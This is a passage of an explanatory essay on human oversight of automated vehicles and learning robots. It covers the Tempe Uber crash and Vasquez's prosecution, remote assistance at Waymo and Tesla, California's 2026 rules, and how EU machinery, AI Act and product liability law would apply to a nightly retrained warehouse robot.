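Maricopa County's prosecutors had previously worked with Uber, so they passed the case to Polk, the attorney of Yavapai County, also in Arizona. In March 2019, she wrote that there was "no basis for criminal liability" for the company, without giving reasons (Polk, 2019). She also doubted that the video of the collision showed what the person in the driver's seat could have seen, and recommended an expert analysis. Meyer (2019) reported in Fortune that Uber had settled with Herzberg's family and ended its testing in Arizona, where the governor had already suspended it.

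Prosecutors charged Vasquez with negligent homicide in September 2020, according to *Navigating Autonomous Vehicles Levels*, which questions whether anyone could reasonably be expected to respond instantly in such a situation. In July 2023, she pleaded guilty to endangerment, and a judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation. The prosecutor told the court that Vasquez had "one job and one job only". Her lawyer argued that Uber had made such a crash inevitable by putting her in the car alone.

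The Tempe case may be an example of what the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls a moral crumple zone. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019) argues that human operators can absorb the moral and legal blame when a complex automated system fails, even though they had only limited control over it. This protects the technology and the company behind it.

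Much of the Tempe case fits this description. Although a court convicted only Vasquez, other people at Uber chose the one-second pause, switched off Volvo's automatic braking, programmed the software to discard Herzberg's earlier positions, and decided that one operator was enough.

But "limited control" doesn't describe her position very well in the seconds before the crash. She had a steering wheel, a brake pedal and a clear view, and could probably have prevented the crash or made it less severe by watching the road. A crumple zone in the strict sense is someone blamed for a failure they couldn't have stopped.

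Uber also paid a settlement, lost its Arizona test programme and received severe public criticism from the NTSB, which by law doesn't assign blame or liability. So Elish's idea explains the criminal outcome better than the cause of the crash. Vasquez was responsible for not watching, and Uber for a system in which one person's lapse of attention could be fatal, even though the company knew from its own checks that operators used their phones.

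### What Waymo's remote staff may do

Waymo's robotaxis carry passengers with nobody behind the wheel. When it is unclear how a car should proceed, it can contact a remote assistance agent. At a US Senate hearing in February 2026, Waymo's safety chief revealed that some of these agents work in the Philippines, as Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles* (2026) reports. Senator Edward Markey had just asked seven companies to explain how they use such staff.

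*Aurora Responses to Request for Information* (Interiano, 2026) gives the distinction that most of the industry relies on. A remote assistant offers information or advice, while the vehicle's software drives and decides how to carry out a suggestion safely. Aurora's assistants cannot steer, brake or accelerate its driverless trucks.

Waymo's letter to Markey, dated 17 February, describes a similar arrangement. The agents' tasks range from checking whether a car is clean to suggesting a path around an obstacle. They don't watch any car continuously. A request goes to whichever qualified agent is free, and an answer takes seconds on average. Meanwhile the car keeps driving and usually solves the problem before the answer arrives. The car can reject the agent's advice.

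A more experienced team in the United States handles collisions, the police and towing. Its specially trained members can prompt a stopped car to move off a fast road at 2 mph, but Waymo said nobody had used this tool outside training.

According to Waymo (2026), about 70 agents were on duty worldwide at any given time in February, for a fleet of 3,000 cars. That is about one agent for every 43 cars, close to the reported maximum of 50 shop robots for each person watching them from Manila. About half of Waymo's agents work in Arizona and Michigan, and the other half in two Philippine cities.

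Vasquez had to watch one car constantly, whereas Waymo's agents wait for requests. This largely spares them the decline in attention that Mackworth studied, but no agent will notice a mistake unless the car requests help. Waymo says that the software alone is responsible for avoiding collisions. The agents help when the software can't determine how to proceed, so they probably couldn't have saved Herzberg.

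### When the advice is wrong

All seven companies assured Senator Edward J. Markey that their vehicles would ignore dangerous advice. His office's *Remote Back Seat Operators* (2026) gives a counterexample from an NTSB investigation, in which a Waymo car illegally passed a school bus that had its stop sign extended after relying on incorrect information from a remote agent.

One incident can't show how often this happens, but it exposes a weakness in the safeguard. A car can easily reject a suggested path if its sensors detect a cyclist there, but it can't as easily reject a wrong answer to a question its own software couldn't resolve, which is when the agent's advice matters most.

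Markey's office also criticises Waymo for using staff abroad. Signals between cars and agents take about 250 milliseconds each way from the Philippines, compared with 150 from the US centres. The delay is a fairly weak objection when agents are giving advice, since the extra tenth of a second is small next to the seconds an agent needs to look at the scene and answer. The objection about licences is stronger, because agents in the Philippines need a local driving licence instead of an American one, though Waymo says it trains them on the road rules where its cars operate. It isn't clear from the senator's report where the agent in the school bus case worked.

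None of the seven companies would disclose how often its vehicles need help, though the workload of remote agents depends on it. Waymo has 70 agents on duty and provides 400,000 trips a week, or about 34 trips per agent per hour. If one trip in ten led to a request, an agent would get one about every 18 minutes. If every trip did, an agent would get one every 1 minute 46 seconds, and [queues like those in a robot fleet](#) would become a serious concern.

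Waymo calls the number of requests a trade secret and says the raw count is not very informative, because the car resolves most requests itself. That objection is fair, but Markey also asked how often human input changed a car's driving plan. The public could learn much more from that figure about how independent the cars are.

### Tesla's monitors and remote drivers

When Tesla launched its robotaxi service in Austin, Texas, in June 2025, it put a safety monitor in the front passenger seat. The monitor could watch the road, as Vasquez was supposed to, but had no steering wheel or pedals in front of them.

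Tesla's remote operators have more control over the car than Waymo's agents do. In a letter to Markey dated 26 March 2026, Tesla explained what its operators may do.

| | Waymo | Tesla |
|---|---|---|
| Can remote staff suggest a path? | Yes, but the car may reject it | Yes, and they may change the car's path |
| Can they drive the car directly? | No, apart from the unused 2 mph tool for leaving a fast road | Yes, as a last resort and at no more than 10 mph |
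| Do they watch cars continuously? | No, they answer requests | No, they answer requests |
| Where do they work? | Arizona, Michigan and the Philippines | Austin and Palo Alto, California |
| How many are on duty? | About 70 | Not disclosed |

Direct control lets Tesla move a car out of a bad position without waiting for someone to reach it. But an operator shared between cars can drive only one at a time, and any delay in the connection is more dangerous when the operator is driving. Markey's office cites research suggesting that a delay of 300 milliseconds can make remote driving unsafe. In that time, a car travels about 1.3 metres at 10 mph and about 6 metres at 45 mph. Tesla's speed limit reduces the risk considerably, but 1.3 metres is enough to hit somebody standing in front of the car. Tesla gave Markey no figures for its own delay.

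Its remote operators also need the driving software's approval before they can take control. This protects against a clumsy or malicious operator, but it could prevent a person from intervening when the software is at fault.

### California's rules

The United States has no federal standards for remote assistance, according to Markey's office. California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) adopted new rules for autonomous vehicles on 28 April 2026. The California State Assembly (2026) calls them the department's most significant update since it first allowed driverless testing in 2018.

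The rules cover both people who drive a vehicle remotely and those who only advise it. According to the California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit*, the rules set licensing qualifications and permit and training requirements. Companies must also report system failures, hard braking and stuck vehicles. If public safety requires it, the DMV can limit the size of a company's fleet, how fast and where its vehicles drive, or the weather they drive in. Digital Policy Alert reports that provisions on emergency response took effect on 1 July.

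These rules address some of what went wrong in Tempe, where Arizona had no process for approving test programmes on safety grounds. The power to restrict a fleet is especially useful because it applies to the company instead of the operator. Reports of stuck vehicles should also reveal some failures of remote assistance, but not wrong advice that keeps a car moving, as in the school bus case.

### Do the cars learn from their helpers?

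Uber's operators were part of its development process. They marked unusual behaviour on the tablet and, after taking over, could label the event as critical or as a less dangerous problem with the software. Uber used its Tempe operation to collect data for improving the system. The NTSB doesn't describe any automatic training on the operators' steering or braking, so the operators were closer to graders than to people who teach a robot arm by correcting it.

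It is less clear whether companies in 2026 use remote agents' work to train their driving software. Waymo logs every interaction between an agent and a car, and says that software improvements have reduced requests per mile. It doesn't say whether the agents' answers helped to train that software. Tesla logs all remote actions and audits selected sessions every week, but doesn't mention training either. Aurora says it reviews recorded sessions for "product enhancements", which could mean training the driving software or just improving the agents' screens.

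Using the answers for training would make sense, since each one comes from a situation that was difficult for the car. But if a company treated all its agents' advice as good examples, as RECAP does with human corrections, the wrong answer about the school bus would train other cars to make the same mistake unless an audit removed it.

The logs would still omit cases like the Tempe crash, where the car's software identified the danger too late to send a request for help.

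## European law: what human oversight of a learning robot requires

European Union (EU) law has no category for someone who supervises a robot and teaches it at the same time. But the AI Act, the Machinery Regulation and the Product Liability Directive regulate parts of that job.

Suppose that in March 2027 a manufacturer sells a wheeled robot with one arm that moves boxes around a warehouse. A remote operator looks after ten of these robots. When one gets stuck, the operator takes over, frees it and hands back control. Every night the manufacturer retrains the policy on the day's corrections, and the robots start work with the new version the next morning.

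| Date | What starts to apply |
|---|---|
| 27 July 2026 | The Omnibus, which amends the AI Act and the Machinery Regulation |
| 9 December 2026 | The Product Liability Directive, for products that reach the market after this date |
| 20 January 2027 | The Machinery Regulation |
| 2 December 2027 | The AI Act's rules for high-risk uses such as evaluating workers |
| 2 August 2028 | The AI Act's rules for high-risk AI in products such as medical devices, and at the latest the matching rules for machinery |

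The robot has to meet the machinery and liability rules from its first day, but the AI-specific rules for machinery may take effect up to 17 months later.

### When a robot counts as high-risk

The AI Act's strictest duties apply to high-risk AI systems. A robot's software belongs to this class if it meets two conditions:

1. It is a safety component of a product that EU safety law covers, or it is such a product itself.
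2. That law requires an outside body to assess the product before sale.

*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, redefined "safety component". The term now covers components intended to prevent or reduce risks to people or property, and components whose failure would endanger them. Software that only makes a product faster or more convenient doesn't count, unless its failure would put somebody at risk.

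Whether a machine meets the second condition depends on the European Union's *Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council on machinery* (2023), the Machinery Regulation. It requires an outside assessment when a system with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour" uses machine learning to perform a safety function, such as stopping a robot arm when somebody comes close.

The classification therefore depends on how the robot is built. If a laser scanner with fixed rules stops the robot for people and the policy only handles boxes, the policy is probably not high-risk, even though it changes every night. If the policy also learns when to slow down for people, the robot needs an outside assessment and that part of its software is high-risk. A manufacturer can avoid the strictest rules by keeping learned software out of the safety functions, which will often also be the safer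 design.

The meaning of "self-evolving" is less clear. It could cover only robots that change themselves while they work, or any safety system built with machine learning. The narrow reading would exclude the warehouse robot, because its policy stays fixed all day and the manufacturer replaces it at night. Intertek (2025), a testing company, points out that the regulation gives no explicit technical definition, and argues that the term reaches further than many technologists assume. Intertek would gain business from a broad reading, but the text leaves room for one. The law firm Paul, Weiss notes that the European Commission has issued draft guidelines on high-risk classification under the AI Act, which may settle some borderline cases.

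Under the AI Act, software can also be high-risk because of how it is used, for example to monitor and evaluate workers. ROVE and HABC score an operator's movements to decide how the policy should learn from them. If an employer used the same scores to decide which operators to keep, the scoring software would probably be high-risk even if the robot wasn't.

### What the Omnibus changed for machinery

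Under the original AI Act, a high-risk machine would have had to comply with both the AI Act and the Machinery Regulation. The Omnibus ended most of this overlap. Only a few parts of the AI Act still apply directly to high-risk AI in machinery, including the classification rule and an article on testing in real-world conditions. Article 14, the rule on human oversight, no longer applies directly.

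Instead, the Commission must write matching requirements into the Machinery Regulation that apply by 2 August 2028. In May 2026, before the final text, the law firm Taylor Wessing (2026) described the change as a clear shift towards product safety rules for each sector.

The Omnibus lists the parts of the AI Act that the new requirements must reflect, including human oversight, risk management, accuracy, logs, monitoring after sale and the reporting of serious incidents. The list leaves out Article 26, which requires a company that uses a high-risk system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. The warehouse company may therefore have no AI-specific duty to choose a competent overseer, though it would still have to train its workers under general workplace safety law.

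The amended AI Act requires companies to support the AI literacy of staff who operate their systems, but that article isn't among the few that still apply to high-risk AI in machinery. Read literally, the law has the odd result that companies must support the operators of less risky robots but not those of riskier ones. The Commission could correct this when it writes the machinery requirements, but those cover how manufacturers design machines, so they are a poor place for duties on employers.

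### What Article 14 asks of an overseer

Article 14 still matters for robots because the new machinery requirements must reflect it. The European Commission's *Article 14* gives the text as it stood on 27 July 2026. The provider, usually the company that develops the system, must design it so that the people who oversee it can:

- understand what it can and can't do, and monitor it for anomalies
- stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output
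- interpret its output correctly
- decide not to use it, or override what it does
- interrupt it with a stop button or something similar that brings it to a safe halt.

The remote operator is the obvious overseer in the warehouse, since they can already stop a robot and take control of it. Understanding the robot is harder because its policy changes every night. An operator who learned on Monday that the robot grips wet boxes badly may be wrong about that by Thursday. The operator would need a short note each morning on what the new version does better and worse.

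Article 14 also lets the overseer decide not to use the system in a particular situation. That arguably covers keeping a faulty robot switched off, though the job advertisement for the operators in Manila didn't mention doing so. It doesn't clearly cover rejecting tonight's update for all ten robots. That decision would probably stay with an engineer at the manufacturer, who may never see the robots at work. The article doesn't prevent a company from having separate overseers for the robots and the updates.

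The rule on automation bias deals with people who trust a machine too much. When a robot learns from people, its training can also rely too much on a person's judgment. Article 15 of the AI Act comes closer to addressing this problem, because it requires developers of high-risk systems that keep learning to limit feedback loops, in which a system's biased outputs influence its later inputs. The warehouse has such a loop, since the operator corrects only the failures that somebody notices, and the next policy is trained on those corrections. It is unclear whether a court would apply Article 15 to it.

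### What the Machinery Regulation requires of a learning robot

The Machinery Regulation has no general rules on overseers, but it has detailed rules on what a machine's control system may do. The right-hand column applies these to the warehouse, partly by inference.

| Requirement | In the warehouse |
|---|---|
| A self-evolving machine must stay within its defined task and movement space | Retraining must not teach the robot to take a short cut through a staff walkway |
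| Neither the machine nor its operators may change its settings or rules in a way that could create a hazard, even during a learning phase | Corrections must not loosen the speed limit near people |
| Reasonably foreseeable human errors must not create a hazard | Operators will sometimes correct badly, so the training has to cope with that |
| It must always be possible to correct a self-evolving machine to keep it safe | The manufacturer probably needs a quick way to restore yesterday's policy |
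| Data on the decisions of a self-evolving machine's safety software must remain available for one year | Investigators can check why the robot did or didn't stop |
| A log of uploaded safety software versions must remain available for five years | Investigators can check which version was running |

The rule on human error is the most useful one for a robot that learns from people. Bad corrections are foreseeable because they were common in the experiments with SiLRI and ROVE. A manufacturer that trained a robot on every correction without checking any would struggle to argue that it had prepared for human error.

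The record-keeping rules may not cover an operator's corrections or the policy trained on them. The five-year log also covers data about an "intervention", but elsewhere the regulation uses that word for changes to the software, so it probably doesn't mean an operator taking control. If a separate scanner handles safety, the policy may not count as safety software either. In that case, the manufacturer could delete both the correction and the policy trained on it without breaking these rules, and investigators could not trace an accident back to the operator's movement.

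The regulation doesn't apply to machines built specially for research and meant only for temporary use in a laboratory, so it probably doesn't cover many of the robot arms in the experiments. Other laws cover most road vehicles.

### Supervisor, driver and teacher

The regulation requires autonomous mobile machinery, such as a robot that drives itself around a warehouse, to have a "supervisory function" where relevant. This function lets a supervisor monitor the machine remotely, though not necessarily continuously, and sends them information and alerts. The supervisor may use it only to stop the machine, start it, or move it to a safe position and a safe state.

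Those commands must work only when the supervisor can see the machine and its working area, directly or through cameras, and the machine's protective devices are operational. The machine must not be able to run unless the supervisory function is active. The regulation makes this function compulsory wherever it is relevant, although CEMA, an association of agricultural machinery makers, describes the supervisor as a possibility that the regulation introduces.

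When the warehouse operator steers the arm around a fallen box, the correction seems to fall outside the supervisory function, because it is neither a stop nor a move to safety. The operator is then closer to what the regulation calls a driver, which includes someone who guides a machine by remote control. A remotely controlled machine must stop by itself if the driver loses control or if no valid signal arrives within a set time.

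So the same person may switch between supervisor and driver many times an hour. The regulation does not address what the robot will learn from them in either role. The distinction could still help engineers design the controls. The danger signal suggested earlier for SiLRI would fit into the supervisory function, and ordinary corrections would go through a separate control.

The regulation also requires the information sent to the supervisor to give a complete and accurate view of the machine's operation and movement. It sets no limit on how many machines one person may supervise. While an operator drives one of ten robots, the other nine can keep working, because the rule requires the supervisory function to be active but doesn't require a check that anyone is watching.

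However, the machine must perform its safety functions by itself, even when it is following a supervisor's order. It must also work in a fenced area, detect people and obstacles, or do both. In the warehouse, the scanner should stop the robot for a pedestrian whether or not the operator has noticed them.

### Does nightly retraining need a new assessment?

All three laws treat some changes after sale as "substantial modifications". Such a change requires a new assessment under the AI Act and the Machinery Regulation, and it can change who is liable under the Product Liability Directive.

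| Law | When a change is substantial | Planned nightly retraining |
|---|---|---|
| AI Act | The provider didn't plan it in the original assessment, and it affects compliance or changes the system's purpose | Not substantial if the provider determined the changes and their effect on performance in advance |
| Machinery Regulation | The manufacturer didn't foresee or plan it, it creates or increases a risk, and the machine needs certain new protective measures as a result | Not substantial as long as it follows the manufacturer's plan |
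| Product Liability Directive | Product safety law treats it as substantial (the directive has its own test where that law sets no threshold) | Would normally follow the Machinery Regulation |

After the Omnibus, the Machinery Regulation's definition is the one that matters for the warehouse robot. The robot probably doesn't need a new assessment every morning, because the manufacturer planned the retraining.

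A manufacturer can plan to retrain a robot every night without knowing what operators will teach it months later. On a generous reading of the law, planning the retraining procedure is enough, but a stricter reading is that the plan covers only results within the range the manufacturer assessed before sale.

The strict reading fits the rest of the regulation better, because the original risk assessment must include planned software updates and any hazards the manufacturer can foresee from the machine's intended evolution. The manufacturer could meet this requirement by setting limits in advance, such as where the robot may go, how fast it may move near people, and which tests each version must pass. A policy that has learned to stack boxes more neatly would stay within those limits, but one that has learned to use a ramp might not. None of the three laws specifies how wide the limits may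 be.

The Machinery Regulation's definition of a substantial modification also leaves out some dangerous changes. A modification is substantial only if the machine then needs new guards or protective devices that require changes to its safety controls, or extra measures for stability or strength. An update that makes a robot brake too late could break the safety requirements, but it may not count as substantial if restoring the old version solves the problem, because the robot then needs no new guard.

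Testing every version before release would catch many such updates, but each release is another chance to miss one. If the checks let a dangerous version through on one night in 1,000, a manufacturer that retrains every night has about a 31% chance of releasing at least one in a year. Retraining weekly would reduce this to about 5%, assuming the same rate per release.

The warehouse company might instead retrain the robots without the manufacturer. Baker McKenzie (2025), a law firm, says the new rules will require people who modify machinery to assess the risk. If the modification is substantial, they must also carry out the new assessment. Fine-tuning services like Physical Intelligence's will make this kind of retraining more common.

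### Who answers for a bad correction

One afternoon a robot gets stuck between two shelves. The operator frees it by reversing it across a staff walkway, which happens to be empty. The training software treats every correction as a good example, as RECAP does. The next morning, a robot reverses across the same walkway and breaks a worker's leg.

Under the Product Liability Directive (Directive (EU) 2024/2853), the worker has to prove that the robot was defective, that they suffered harm, and that the defect caused it, but not that anybody was careless. A manufacturer can usually defend itself by showing that the defect probably didn't exist when it sold the product. It loses this defence if the defect comes from a software update under its control. Here the manufacturer trained and installed the new policy, so it would most likely be liable.

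The directive also requires courts to consider how a product's ability to keep learning affects its safety. Under its introductory text, a manufacturer that designs a product able to develop unexpected behaviour remains liable for harm that behaviour causes. The manufacturer therefore can't avoid liability by arguing that the robot learned the short cut by itself.

The manufacturer owes the injured person just as much when a third party, such as the operator, contributed to the harm. National law decides whether the manufacturer can recover some of the money from the operator's employer.

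Proving a defect in a neural network could be very hard, but in some cases courts must presume a defect unless the manufacturer proves otherwise. For example, they must do so if the injured person shows that the product breaks a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent that kind of harm. If the walkway was outside the robot's defined movement space, the worker would have a strong argument under the Machinery Regulation. Courts must also presume a defect if the manufacturer fails to disclose relevant evidence that it has and is required to hand over, such as the recording of the correction. This rule is less helpful to the worker if the manufacturer has already deleted the recording.

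The operator isn't liable under the directive, which applies to manufacturers, importers and certain other businesses. But the directive doesn't replace national negligence or criminal law, so it wouldn't prevent a prosecution like Rafaela Vasquez's after the Tempe crash.

The outcome is less certain if the warehouse company retrained the robot outside the manufacturer's control. If the change was substantial, the company can become liable as if it were the manufacturer. Otherwise, the worker may have no manufacturer to hold liable, because the original manufacturer could argue that the defect arose later and the warehouse company might not count as a manufacturer. The worker could still argue that the original design was defective because it let anybody teach the robot to enter a walkway, or could rely on national law.

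The directive covers injuries, medically recognised psychological harm and damage to private property. It wouldn't cover damage to the robot or to boxes the company uses only for business.

### Whether people can pay this much attention

Rules on human oversight can demand more attention than people have. Mackworth's experiment showed how soon attention fades, and knowing about automation bias doesn't make it last longer. In the warehouse, an operator who divides an hour equally between ten robots can watch each for six minutes. IAPP's *EU AI Act shines light on human oversight needs* quotes one practitioner's warning that "too many people perceive human oversight as a panacea". It adds that people don't always judge an AI system's decisions well, partly because it can be unclear how the system reached them.

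Defenders of Article 14 can reply that it doesn't require anyone to watch a screen all day. Under the European Commission's text, oversight should be proportionate to the risks and the system's autonomy, and it is especially important for risks that remain after the other safety requirements have been applied. On this reading, the overseer is an extra protection, and the provider has to make oversight possible.

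The Machinery Regulation addresses this better. Its ergonomics rules require designers to take into account the principle of "avoiding monitoring that requires lengthy concentration". Designers must also treat an emergency stop as a backup to other safeguards, never as a substitute. A manufacturer would struggle to defend a warehouse robot that relied on its operator the way Uber's test car relied on Vasquez. Where relevant, a self-evolving machine should also tell its operators what it is about to do and why, much as the headset preview does in PHIL.

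This answer works best for dangers that a sensor can detect, such as a person in the robot's path. The regulation also calls for the machine to alert its supervisor to unforeseen situations, which is difficult when its software can't recognize them. If the robot packs a cracked battery that looks normal, it sends no alert and the scanner doesn't stop it. The policy may then learn from the attempt as if it had succeeded.

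Companies and regulators also need a way to check whether oversight works in practice. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) examines this problem. An inspector can easily confirm that a stop button exists and that the operator has attended a course, but would learn more by staging failures during ordinary shifts, without warning the operator, and counting how many the operator stops in time. Even 30 successes out of 30 would leave some doubt, since an operator who misses one failure in ten has about a 4% chance of achieving that. Because the policy changes every night, the company would have to repeat the test as the robot's failures changed.
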